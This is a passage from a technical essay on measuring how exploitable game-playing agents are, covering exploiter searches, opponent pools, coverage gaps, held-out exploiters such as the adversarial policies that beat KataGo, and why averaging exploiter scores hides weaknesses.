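In the same work, Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against two AlphaZero Go agents that had learned to value positions in different ways. The exploiters won roughly 20% of games against one agent and 40% against the other. The agent that was harder to exploit had won only 23% of its games against the other agent, so Timbers and colleagues presented the pair as an example of how the weaker agent in head-to-head play can have the better worst case.

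That reading is doubtful. A copy of either agent, playing each colour equally often, would win half its games against the original. If the exploiters also alternated colours, both did worse than a copy would, and the difference between 20% and 40% may show only that one search failed more badly than the other. A change in training supports this suspicion. Timbers and colleagues restarted training with an agent limited to simulating one continuation per move, then raised the limit in stages to the usual 800, carrying the exploiter's network forward each time. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%.

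Results were worse in chess. In the 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues took snapshots of an AlphaZero agent as it trained and searched for an exploiter against each. The search succeeded against the snapshot from 50,000 training steps but failed against every snapshot from 100,000 onwards. They attribute the failure to the exploiter starting with a random network and never winning a game, which left it with no signal about which moves were better.

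The later chess agents could still be beaten. With its search switched on, the agent could beat the public chess program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher. Stockfish on a higher setting was an obvious exploiter to try, and it needed no training. Timbers and colleagues ran the failed search for an exploiter three times as a check, but this didn't expose the problem either. The results were similar each time, as one would expect when every run starts with an exploiter that has almost no chance of winning. They suggest starting the exploiter from a network that has already learned the game through self-play (playing against itself). The staged opponents in Go address the same difficulty by making early wins possible.

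A failed search for an exploiter can also be mistaken for proof that an agent is strong. In the doctoral dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) tests agents in two-player Atari games by training a standard reinforcement learning program against each and recording the highest smoothed reward it reaches. In Boxing, the exploiter's best result against one agent, Nash-DQN, was −90. Ding treats such negative results as showing that the agent is not exploitable. But the games are symmetric, so a copy of Nash-DQN would average zero against it, and a best response can't do worse than the copy. The exploiter therefore fell at least 90 points short of a best response, and a better exploiter might still win.

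The exploiter in Ding's experiments could find some weaknesses. A Boxing agent trained by ordinary self-play had learned to hide in a corner of the ring. This works against opponents that never learn to look there, but the exploiter found its way to the corner and won by 99 points. The results are good evidence that the corner-hiding agent is exploitable, but weak evidence that Nash-DQN is hard to exploit.

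A search that mostly works can still distort comparisons between agents. In Leduc poker, a small research game, Timbers and colleagues used neural-network exploiters to estimate a NashConv of 4.07 for random play and 4.46 for their A2C agent. The exact values are 4.74 and 4.78, so nearly all of the apparent difference arose because the exploiter learned to beat one opponent better than the other. When they replaced the network with a table that stored separate values for each information set, the estimate for random play rose to 4.72.

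When a search finds an opponent that beats the agent, researchers should also examine how it won. In the 2020 Go experiments, the exploiter kept playing until the board was nearly full, and AlphaZero then passed to end the game, having predicted with high confidence that it had won. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones (stones that can't avoid capture) before counting, and AlphaZero would have won. The computer rules counted those stones, so the exploiter won. This is a real weakness under the programmed rules, but anyone estimating how well the agent would do against people should discount it.

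### Checking what a search can find

To interpret a low score, an evaluator needs to know how well the search finds weaknesses that exist. Naboulsi measured this in an unreviewed preprint by comparing the search's estimates with exact values in small takeover auctions. The test agents were the mixtures of near-equilibrium and random bidding, and the exploiter was a network trained with PPO, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm.

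| Private estimates of the company's worth, per bidder | Exact exploitability | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| One | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| One | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Three | 0.966 | 0.942 |
| Three | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| Three | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Three | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The first result is slightly above the exact value. This is possible because payoffs were averaged over a finite number of games, with sampling errors of around 0.01; with true payoffs, the result would be a lower bound. The search became unreliable at values well above 0.01. With one estimate per bidder, it followed the exact values down to about 0.04, then missed a growing share. With three estimates, it started to fall short at about 0.10.

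In the game with eight estimates per bidder, Naboulsi's search gave 0.999 for random bidding, 0.071 for a naive bidder who ignores that the winner has probably overestimated the company's worth, and 0.000 for policies trained with PPO and a related algorithm, PPG. Naboulsi concludes that the trained policies are exploitable by less than about 0.04.

The calibration doesn't quite support that limit. With three estimates, the smallest weakness the search could reliably measure had already grown to 0.10, which is larger than the weakness it found in the naive bidder, and nobody has measured it for eight. In a separate test, sampling noise did not grow with up to four estimates, but that test did not measure the search's tendency to miss weaknesses. Naboulsi also doubled the exploiter's training and widened its network, which left the results for the random and naive bidders unchanged. This check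 would have been more useful on the trained policies, because the search had found no weaknesses in them.

The trained policies are probably harder to exploit than the naive bidder, because even with three estimates the search found more than half of a weakness of 0.05. A result of zero is therefore some evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. But the test agents sometimes bid at random, so they make mistakes everywhere. A trained network may instead have one serious fault in a rare situation, and good results on the mixtures do not show that the search would find it. The naive bidder is a better test in this respect because its fault is systematic.

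An agent that plays perfectly is another useful test, because its true exploitability is zero. Ding trained exploiters against exact equilibrium policies in two small, randomly generated games and got estimates of −0.027 and −0.082. These errors are small compared with the scores of the weaker agents, which ranged up to 1.239. But in the second game, Ding's two best agents scored 0.017 and 0.071. These scores differ by less than the error against perfect play, so the agents' order could easily be wrong.

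#### More algorithms, more training

In a game with no exact answers, evaluators can vary the search and look for higher scores. Repeating a run with different random starting points guards against bad luck but not against a flaw that all the runs share, as the chess experiments showed, so it helps to use algorithms that work in different ways. Li, Wang and Jin (2026) do this in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, an unreviewed preprint, for games with up to ten thousand players. In these games, the other players affect each player only through the overall distribution of their situations. The researchers train exploiters with two reinforcement learning algorithms, add a simple exploiter that looks one step ahead, and report the largest of the three results. Exploitability here means what one player could gain by deviating alone.

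The paper's use of three methods is good practice, but the way it scales the result makes it hard to interpret. It divides the gain by the largest possible reward per step times the number of steps, then divides again by a quantity that reflects how quickly future rewards lose weight. The combined divisor is far larger than the total reward anyone could earn. In Battle, a team combat game, the planner looks 100 steps ahead. If the gain covers the same 100 steps, the paper's formulas imply that the scaled figure can never exceed 0.02, so any agent would get the reported result of under 0.05, however exploitable it was. An evaluator should work out the highest score that a perfect exploiter could get on the chosen scale.

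In the preprint *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the exploiter's network instead. Their agent, Solly, plays a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat, which matters because a player may have to bid at a particular point to exploit a weakness. In the three-player game, the exploiters did about equally well in all three seats. A network with layers four times as large did no better.

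That result makes it less likely that the exploiter was too small. It doesn't show whether a different learning algorithm would have found a better exploit, or whether one million training steps were enough. Training for longer is a separate check, and it is useful if it continues until the score has stopped rising for some time. Even a flat curve can mislead, because the chess exploiter's score would also have stayed flat at the bottom of its range.

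#### People as exploiters

Human opponents can try ideas that a training algorithm would take a long time to find. Dewey and colleagues recruited former Wall Street traders with decades of Liar's Poker experience. Five of them each played 20 hands against Solly in the two-player game with three digits per player. The results below are in units per 100 hands, with standard errors.

| Opponent of Solly | Hands | Opponent's winnings |
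|---|---|---|
| Experienced human players | 100 | 4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 12 ± 3 |

The trained exploiter clearly beat Solly. The traders' result is too uncertain to show whether they had any advantage over Solly, or whether they did better or worse than the exploiter. Each trader also played only twenty hands, which gave them little chance to discover Solly's habits, such as its frequent use of a rule that lets a challenged player raise the bid. In the three-player game, Solly used this rule in about a third of hands, and the human players in about 8%. The matches are reasonable evidence that Solly can compete with experienced players, but they barely tested how badly it can be beaten. To test that, the same people would need thousands of hands, records of Solly's past play and a reward for finding a weakness.

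Access to the agent's policy can also turn a weak opponent into a useful one. All the language models that Dewey and colleagues tried lost to Solly when playing unaided. When the researchers showed them the probabilities Solly would use for their current hand, most did better, and some came out ahead. A model that followed those probabilities exactly would have played as a copy of Solly and broken even, so any real profit must have come from decisions where a model departed from them.

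### How hard the exploit is to find

The amount of work a search takes can also distinguish agents with nearly the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, because any opponent who keeps betting wins its ante every hand. A policy from seven iterations of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01. The exploiter eventually did about as well against both, but it needed more training to beat the CFR+ policy. In the 2020 Go experiments, the exploiter also had to train for much longer when AlphaZero had more computing time per move, though it eventually won at every setting.

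An evaluator can report how hard an agent is to exploit by fixing a target score and recording how many games or training steps the exploiter needed to reach it. If the evaluator fixes the amount of training instead, the exploiter's score depends both on how serious the agent's weaknesses are and on how long they take to find. Dewey and colleagues trained every exploiter for one million steps and found that its average reward in the three-player game fell from about 1.0 against an early version of Solly to about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have lost most of its weaknesses as it trained, or it may have kept some that take more than a million steps to find. The first explanation would become more likely if exploiters trained for ten million steps also averaged only about 0.25.

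The effort needed to exploit an agent depends on the search method as much as on the agent. The Go exploiter that trained against gradually stronger opponents reached scores that the earlier exploiter never approached, so the same agent can look nearly impossible or fairly easy to exploit. A successful search shows that the effort it used was enough, but a better method might have needed less. Imperfect searches therefore make an agent look safer than it is, because they understate how much an opponent could win and overstate how hard winning is.

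Access to the agent also affects how hard it is to find an exploit. Timbers and colleagues let their exploiters consult the agent's probabilities throughout the search and used about 130 specialised processors per experiment. An outsider who could only play against the agent would have a harder time. This might justify giving more weight to ordinary match results when few people have access to the agent. But Lisý and Bowling's exploiter needed only a simple rule and some well-chosen restrictions to win several big blinds per hand. And once someone has found an exploit, others can copy it with almost no effort for as long as the agent stays the same.

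## Estimating exploitability from a finite pool of opponents

An evaluator who has several exploiters can play the agent against each one and keep the highest exploit score. The exploiters form the *opponent pool*, and the highest score is the agent's *within-pool exploitability*. With P for the pool and π₁ for the agent's policy:

within-pool exploitability(π₁) = max over π₂ in P of u₂(π₁, π₂) − v₂

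Exploitability has the same formula, except that the maximum runs over every possible opponent. The difference between the two maxima is the *coverage gap*:

coverage gap(π₁) = max over all π₂ of u₂(π₁, π₂) − max over π₂ in P of u₂(π₁, π₂)

Adding these two lines cancels the pool's maximum and leaves:

exploitability(π₁) = within-pool exploitability(π₁) + coverage gap(π₁)

The gap is never negative, because the pool is a subset of the possible opponents. In the appendix of *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues derive the same identity for NashConv, with one gap per player.

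The evaluator measures only the first term. Playing more games makes that measurement more precise but doesn't change the coverage gap, because the gap depends on which opponents are in the pool. Computing an exact best response would reveal the gap, but it would also make the pool unnecessary.

### A pool without paper

The agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% has an exploitability of 0.3, and only an opponent that always plays paper wins that much against it on average. Suppose the evaluator starts without that opponent in the pool and adds one exploiter at a time.

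| Pool | Within-pool exploitability | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock, always scissors | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a copy of the agent | 0 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus a player who tosses a coin between rock and paper | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus always paper | 0.3 | 0 |

The evaluator would find no weakness with either of the first two pools, even after a million rounds. The negative estimate from the first pool is a warning sign, because true exploitability can't be negative. Adding the copy removes that sign but gives the evaluator no new information about the agent.

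The estimate never falls as the pool grows, because the previous best exploiter is still in the pool. But it may not rise. For example, adding a hundred players who choose only between rock and scissors would leave the first row at −0.1.

Drawing a member of the pool at random before each game earns an average of the members' payoffs, which can't exceed the best member's payoff. The evaluator therefore only needs to test each member separately.

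Randomly choosing one pool member to play the whole game can't score higher on average than the best member, but switching between members during the game can. Suppose an agent plays rock in the first round and scissors in the second. Always-paper wins one round and loses the other, for a total of 0. Always-rock ties and then wins, for a total of 1. A player that opens with paper and switches to rock wins both rounds, for a total of 2. A policy that switches between existing exploiters during a game can therefore be worth adding to the pool.

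Even a pool that contains every policy used in some equilibrium of the full game may fail to show how exploitable a particular policy is, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, pass, which tied with everything. Two players who always passed would be in equilibrium, since neither could gain by switching. But a pool containing only always-pass would score 0 against every agent, including one that always plays rock.

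### When the pool defines the game

Some researchers use "exploitability" for the within-pool quantity. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) study attackers and defenders of simulated computer networks. They define exploitability as the largest gain either side could make by switching to another policy in its own finite pool. This suits their goal of solving the game between two given pools with as few simulations as possible. But even when exploitability is zero by this definition, an attacker from outside the pool might do better.

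*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) includes an example where the two meanings give different values. Player 1 has all three moves of rock-paper-scissors available, and player 2 has only rock. In equilibrium, player 1 always plays paper and player 2 always plays rock. Neither can gain by switching within their own pool, so the within-pool total is 0. In the full game, the total is 2, because player 2 could switch to scissors, which is missing from their pool, and earn +1 instead of −1. Player 1 adds nothing to the gap because paper is already the best reply to rock.

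### Forty-three programs and eight learners

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer to how large the coverage gap is with a reasonable pool. In its game, two players play an episode of 1,000 consecutive rounds of rock-paper-scissors and can base each move on earlier rounds. Each round scores as before and the game value is still zero, so an exploiter's average total per episode is its exploit score, with a maximum of 1,000.

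The pool consists of 43 programs from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and Billings added the other 18, which are mostly simple programs, such as one that always plays rock. The better entries try to predict the opponent's next move from the history of play. IocaineBot, which won the first competition, makes several predictions, accounts for ways the opponent might be trying to outguess it, and uses whichever approach would have done best so far.

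Lanctot and colleagues played every pair of programs for 1,000 episodes and, for each of the 43 programs, recorded the highest average score that any program achieved against it. They then trained eight exploiters against each program separately. Four used Q-learning, which stores a value for each move in each situation, and four used IMPALA, a neural-network method. Within each group, one exploiter received the last round as input, and the others received the last three, five and ten. The best result among the eight was a second estimate of the program's exploitability.

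| Estimate of exploitability | Lowest | Average over the 43 programs | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program in the pool | 1.2 | 316.1 | 1,000 |
| Best of eight learned exploiters | 4.8 | 420.3 | 1,000 |

The pool's average was 75.2% of the learned exploiters' average, and for most programs the ratio was between 50% and 100%. Lanctot and colleagues considered this consistent enough to use the pool, which needs far less computation, for most of their later measurements.

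The 75.2% is a ratio of two averages, and a few very weak programs raise it. Five of the 43 lose by at least 997 points to some other member of the pool. No exploiter can win by more than 1,000, so the pool underestimates how badly these five can be beaten by at most 3 points. Without them, the pool's average falls to 226 and the learned exploiters' average is at least 344, so the ratio is at most 66%. An evaluator is more likely to be testing a program like one of the other 38 than one that always plays rock.

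The learned figure is also only a lower bound, and for some programs the true value is easy to work out. Three of the simple programs play a fixed sequence of moves whatever the opponent does. An opponent that knows the sequence can win every round, so each of these programs has an exploitability of 1,000.

| Program | Where its moves come from | Within-pool exploitability | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
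| PiBot | Digits of pi | 81 | 919 |
| TextBot | The text of the competition rules | 185 | 815 |
| DeBruijn81 | Sequences in which every short pattern appears | 302 | 698 |

The prediction programs look for habits and reactions, and the digits of pi have neither. A learned exploiter could have done much better, because the last ten moves usually identify the position in a sequence of 1,000. If any learned exploiter did learn the sequence, the pool found about 8% of what that exploiter found in PiBot. If none did, the learned estimate is also far too low for PiBot. Either way, the usual range of 50% to 100% doesn't describe how much of a program's true exploitability the pool will find.

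#### Much better against the pool, just as exploitable

The same benchmark contains a more striking case, though Lanctot and colleagues don't present it as one. They built players from Chinchilla, a family of language models. The model predicts the opponent's next move from the game's history, and the player always chooses the move that beats the prediction. The results are averages over ten runs.

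| Size of the model (parameters) | Within-pool exploitability | Program that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 323.0 | IocaineBot |
| 1 billion | 174.7 | PhasenBott |
| 7 billion | 165.4 | PhasenBott |
| 70 billion | 45.8 | PhasenBott |

None of these players uses randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model and its instructions could compute every move in advance and win all 1,000 rounds. All four therefore have an exploitability of 1,000. The within-pool figure is 277 points lower for the largest model than for the smallest, which makes the largest look about seven times safer, but its coverage gap is larger by the same amount.

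The improvement against the pool still matters in practice, because it means the larger models are harder to beat for human-written programs that can only watch them play, and the developer may expect opponents of this kind. But the 45.8 is not an estimate of how badly the player can be beaten.

An evaluator can also use the table for a quick check on the pool, by removing the most successful exploiter and seeing how far the estimate falls. The one-billion-parameter model's result drops from 174.7 to 145.6 without PhasenBott, while the smallest model's drops only from 323.0 to 315.3 without IocaineBot. A large drop means that the estimate depends on a single exploiter that the evaluator happened to have, so the pool may well be missing other useful ones. A small drop is less informative, because the next-best exploiter may work in much the same way as the one removed.

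Researchers still use the within-pool measure for this game. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write players as readable programs, and its least exploitable method scored 25.2 ± 20.3. That is a good result against the pool, but the margin of error is nearly as large as the score. The language model can already see its opponents' source code when it writes a new program, so the researchers could also give it a finished program and ask it to write an exploiter for that program alone. They would probably learn more from that exploiter than from another program from the early 2000s.

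### Choosing whom to add

The best addition to a pool is a best response to the agent, which closes the gap at once. When the evaluator can't compute one, the alternatives are to search for one, as in the previous section, or to borrow exploiters that somebody built for another purpose. The standard way to build a general pool is the *double oracle* method, which grows a pool for each player at the same time:

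1. Start with one or two policies per player.
2. Work out the payoff for every pairing and find an equilibrium of this small game. It is usually a mixture of policies.
3. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's mixture, considering every policy in the full game.
4. Add the best responses to the pools and return to step 2. Stop when neither player can improve on the mixture.

If both players start with only rock, the method adds paper, then scissors, and then stops. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, adapts the method to large games by replacing the exact best response in step 3 with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. PSRO can stop too early if the training fails to find an improvement.

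Wang and colleagues measured how quickly such pools close the coverage gap. At an equilibrium of the small game, no policy in either pool can improve on the mixture, so the within-pool part is zero and an exact best response in the full game measures only the coverage gap. In three-card Kuhn poker, the gap fell to about zero after about 20 best-response calculations with their method and about 55 with an older one. In Leduc poker, the pools grew to about 130 policies.

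Building these pools takes a lot of computation. Lanier and colleagues explain that step 2 requires a payoff for every attacker against every defender, and that each payoff takes many simulator runs. With 50 policies on each side, that is 2,500 payoffs. Evaluating one fixed agent against a finished pool of 50 exploiters requires only 50 payoffs.

Double oracle and PSRO produce policies designed to beat the other policies in the procedure, and the agent under test may not be among them. If the agent has a fault that none of those policies share, no policy in the pool was trained to exploit it. At least some exploiters should therefore come from searches against the agent itself, preferably with different algorithms.

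#### Variety, and what kind

A large pool can still consist of near-copies, so researchers have tried to reward variety directly. Liu and colleagues add two such rewards to PSRO. *Behavioural diversity* measures how much a new policy differs from the existing ones in the situations it reaches and the moves it makes there. *Response diversity* is the squared distance between the new policy's payoffs against a list of opponents and the closest payoffs that a mixture of existing policies could achieve.

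Suppose an evaluator tests exploiters on two old agents. Exploiter A wins 1 from the first agent and 0 from the second, while exploiter B wins 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Choosing between A and B by coin toss wins an average of 0.5 from each agent. A new exploiter that also wins 0.5 from each therefore has a response diversity of zero. One that wins 0.8 from each beats the coin toss by 0.3 against both agents, so its response diversity is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

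A newcomer that wins 0.2 from each agent also scores 0.18, because it is just as far from the coin toss in the other direction, yet it is worse against both agents. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy with a bad start may be pushed towards lower payoffs, so they train each policy for payoff and behavioural diversity before rewarding different results. A newcomer is useful to a pool of exploiters if it beats some agent by more than the existing members do.

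Liu and colleagues' experiments give mixed support for variety. In an artificial game with a cycle like that of rock-paper-scissors, a version of PSRO with no reward for variety produced a mixture with an exploitability of 0.132. Adding both rewards gave 0.133, and adding only the reward for behavioural diversity gave 0.411. In a game built from results among 888 StarCraft policies, adding both rewards gave the lowest exploitability, although a best response there could only be one of the 888. Variety alone is evidently not enough to lower exploitability. Small differences can also be important, as in the mazes Liu and colleagues mention, where a slight change of policy can change the reward completely.

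"Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games" argues that exploitability is the wrong way to judge a pool and proposes *population effectivity*, the payoff of the pool's best mixture against its hardest opponent. The paper's method, which combines the two kinds of diversity, usually did best on this measure, by small margins. The measure suits a team that needs an answer to every opponent, but it wouldn't help an evaluator choose exploiters. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool containing only the uniform player gets a perfect score of zero, the same as a pool with all three moves, even though the uniform player breaks even on average against everyone and so can't reveal a weakness.

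### Exploiters that the agent has already met

Developers often train an agent against exploiters so that it learns to defend itself. If the evaluator then tests it on the same exploiters, the agent will usually look hard to exploit. Its within-pool exploitability has fallen, but its true exploitability may not have. If it hasn't, the coverage gap between the two has grown.

To avoid this, an evaluator needs *held-out exploiters*, which were not used to train the agent or to choose it over other versions. The second condition matters because a developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one that does best against a pool has fitted the agent to that pool, even if no version trained on it. IocaineBot's within-pool exploitability of 5.0 has a similar problem. Most of the pool comes from the competition it won, so it became famous partly for doing well against these programs.

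Lanctot and colleagues measured how much a player gains from having trained against its test opponents. A neural-network player that trained against all 43 programs won an average of about 220 points per episode from them. When it was trained on 33 programs and tested on the other ten, over 50 different splits, it won only 120 to 130. More than 40% of its winnings had depended on meeting the test opponents in training. These are averages, not worst cases, but they cast doubt on PopRL's within-pool exploitability of 11.0. PopRL trained against the same 43 programs used to measure that figure, as well as another learning agent, so the figure isn't comparable with one for an agent that had never met those programs.

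#### Training against a crowd

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used two small zero-sum games to test whether training an agent against enough different opponents would prepare it for new ones. Earlier experiments with simulated robots had given them reason to doubt the simpler approach of training against a single exploiter. That training protected the agent from the exploiter it trained with, but repeating the attack produced another one that worked.

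Czempin and Gleave trained each agent for 25 million steps alongside a group of opponents learning to beat it. They then froze the agent and trained new exploiters against it for up to 50 million steps. Each setting had five agents and three exploiters per agent. For comparison, they did the same with agents trained by ordinary self-play.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Fresh exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to come out ahead of the self-play agents, and almost twice as many against agents that had trained with 80 opponents. Exploiters that kept training still eventually beat those agents on average, and preparing each agent and its opponents took 81 times as much training as preparing the agent alone.

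A comparison after all 50 million steps would have favoured the self-play agents, because the exploiters facing them got worse on average after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against self-play agents was less stable. An agent doesn't become less exploitable when its exploiter gets worse, so an evaluator should keep the best version of each exploiter and replay it in fresh games, so that a lucky result doesn't inflate its score.

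The other game, Simple Push, has a defender who knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor who has to work it out. Agents trained against two opponents were clearly harder to exploit than self-play agents, but training against 4, 8 or 16 helped little more. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a few broad strategies. The opponents in each group also differed only in their random starting points, so a larger group may not have contained many more kinds of play.

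### Go programs that kept losing to new exploiters

The clearest evidence for held-out exploiters comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and stones that lose all their adjacent empty points are captured. KataGo uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The exploit scores in this subsection are the exploiters' win rates, so a copy of KataGo would score about 50%.

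Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first trained an exploiter that won 99.9% of games against KataGo with its search switched off. As in the 2020 AlphaZero experiments, KataGo passed too early and lost under computer scoring rules. They then prevented these losses by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. Without search, the defended program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, so it was about as strong.

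An evaluator whose pool contained only the first exploiter would have concluded that the defence worked. Wang and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the defended program, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the exploiter still won 95.7% of games. Its strategy was completely different from the first exploiter's: it led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to protect until it was too late.

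Both exploiters lose to human amateurs at Go, so an evaluator who chose opponents by general playing strength would have left them out of the pool.

#### Three more defences

The ring attack became well known, and human experts learned to use it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three attempts to remove the weakness.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who in December 2022 began starting a small share of the training games from positions based on the ring attack. The original ring exploiter never beat the resulting program, but it won 92% of games after further training against that program, which took 8% of the computation spent on the defence. A separate search found an attack that didn't involve a ring. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then stop it from recapturing.

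For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest exploiter until it stopped improving, then trained the exploiter against the new KataGo. The final program beat all eight exploiters from the earlier rounds. It was still vulnerable to the ninth, which they trained after the program was finished, and to another that they had not used in the arms race.

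| Defended program | New exploiter | KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing rule, 2022 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Official version, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Official version, December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Official version, May 2024 | Ring attack, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
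| After nine rounds | Ring attack, ninth exploiter | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so KataGo was superhuman in every row. The separately trained exploiter in the fifth row used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. The 42% in the last row is less than a copy of the program would score, but it is still revealing because the exploiter's strategy is weak against almost any other opponent.

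The defences helped somewhat. The new exploiters generally won less often when KataGo searched more, and no exploiter in the table won as often against the later programs at high settings as the ring attack had against the 2022 versions. But testing the nine-round program only against the eight exploiters it had beaten would have missed the remaining weakness entirely.

Those eight exploiters also show how hard it is to judge variety by eye. All of them used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a human finds these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another, but learning to stop one version often left KataGo vulnerable to the next. A person choosing a varied pool might have kept one ring attack and thrown out the rest as duplicates. The agent's results against the exploiters are a better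 guide to which ones are duplicates than their appearance.

Three of the intermediate programs in the arms race, from rounds five, six and eight, lost relatively few games to the exploiters trained against them, which made them look more robust than the others. The ninth exploiter beat all three, even at high search settings. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier exploiters had got stuck during training. An evaluator comparing several versions of an agent should therefore play every exploiter against every version. The extra games take little compute compared with training a new exploiter, and they can reveal that an agent looked robust only because its own exploiter was weak.

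Ring attacks also beat the third defence, a professional-level program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small patches, and this might have explained why they misjudge large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

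A successful held-out exploiter rarely stays held out for long, because developers want to fix the weaknesses it exposes. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two-stone attack and the retrained ring attack to the program's training. After that, neither exploiter could give an unbiased test of new versions, and showing that the May 2024 version could still lose to a ring attack required training another exploiter.

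## Why an average over exploiters hides weaknesses

An evaluator with scores from several exploiters may be tempted to report their mean, the *pooled average*. Rock-paper-scissors shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the pool contains always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors, and the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Always-rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p per round on average. Always-paper earns r − s, and always-scissors earns p − r. Adding the three gives:

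(s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0

Each probability appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the pooled average is 0 for every agent. An agent that always plays rock loses every round to always-paper and has an exploitability of 1, but it has the same average as the uniform player, which no opponent can exploit. The pool contains a best response to every agent, so the coverage gap is always zero and the error comes only from averaging.

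The scores cancel because the pooled average is what an opponent would earn by picking a member of the pool at random before each game. With these three members, that opponent is the uniform player, who ties on average with everyone. With other pools, too, picking at random rarely exploits an agent well. The average is still a valid lower bound on exploitability, since a real opponent could play this way, but it can be far below the true value.

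Larger games can have the same problem. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) studies games with three or more moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats the one before it and loses to the one after it. One of the paper's proofs uses the fact that the payoffs of all the moves against any strategy add up to zero. A pool with one exploiter for each move therefore gives every agent an average of 0.

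### Setting negative scores to zero

The obvious fix is to replace negative scores with zero before averaging, so that losing exploiters can't cancel out winning ones. The table shows the resulting averages for five rock-paper-scissors agents.

| Agent's rock, paper, scissors | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors | Plain average | Average with negatives set to zero | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
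| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired average is above zero whenever at least one exploiter wins, so it can separate the uniform player from the others. But it still understates the worst result. Always-paper wins one point per round from the agent in the first row, and the repaired average is a third of that. If only one exploiter in a pool of a hundred wins, the repaired average is a hundredth of that exploiter's score.

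The repair can also rank agents in the wrong order. The agent that plays 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 has a higher repaired average than the one that plays 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, although a best response wins less against it. Two exploiters beat the first agent by modest amounts, and those two losses add up to more than the second agent's single larger loss.

### Two agents in the wrong order

An average can mislead even without cancellation. Suppose four exploiters each play agents A and B in a game that has no draws and gives neither seat an advantage. Each exploiter's score is its win rate, so a copy of either agent would score 50% against the original.

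| Exploiter | Win rate against A | Win rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 35% |
| Second | 5% | 35% |
| Third | 5% | 35% |
| Fourth | 95% | 35% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 35% |
| Highest | 95% | 35% |

By the mean, A is the safer agent. But an opponent who knows these results will choose the fourth exploiter and win 19 games out of 20 against A. The same opponent can't do better than 35% against B with anything in the pool. (All four did worse than a copy of B would, so the evaluator should search harder before calling B safe.)

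If the evaluator then adds six exploiters that each win 5% of games against A and 35% against B, A's mean falls to 14% while B's stays at 35%. A looks more than twice as safe as B, although the fourth exploiter still wins 95% of its games against A.

With n exploiters, of which one wins 95% against A and the rest win 5%, A's mean is:

5% + 90% / n

With two exploiters, A's mean is 50%, so A looks worse than B. With three, the agents tie at 35%. With four or more, A looks better, and with a hundred its mean is 5.9%. Which agent looks better depends on how many harmless exploiters the evaluator happened to include.

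#### Duplicates

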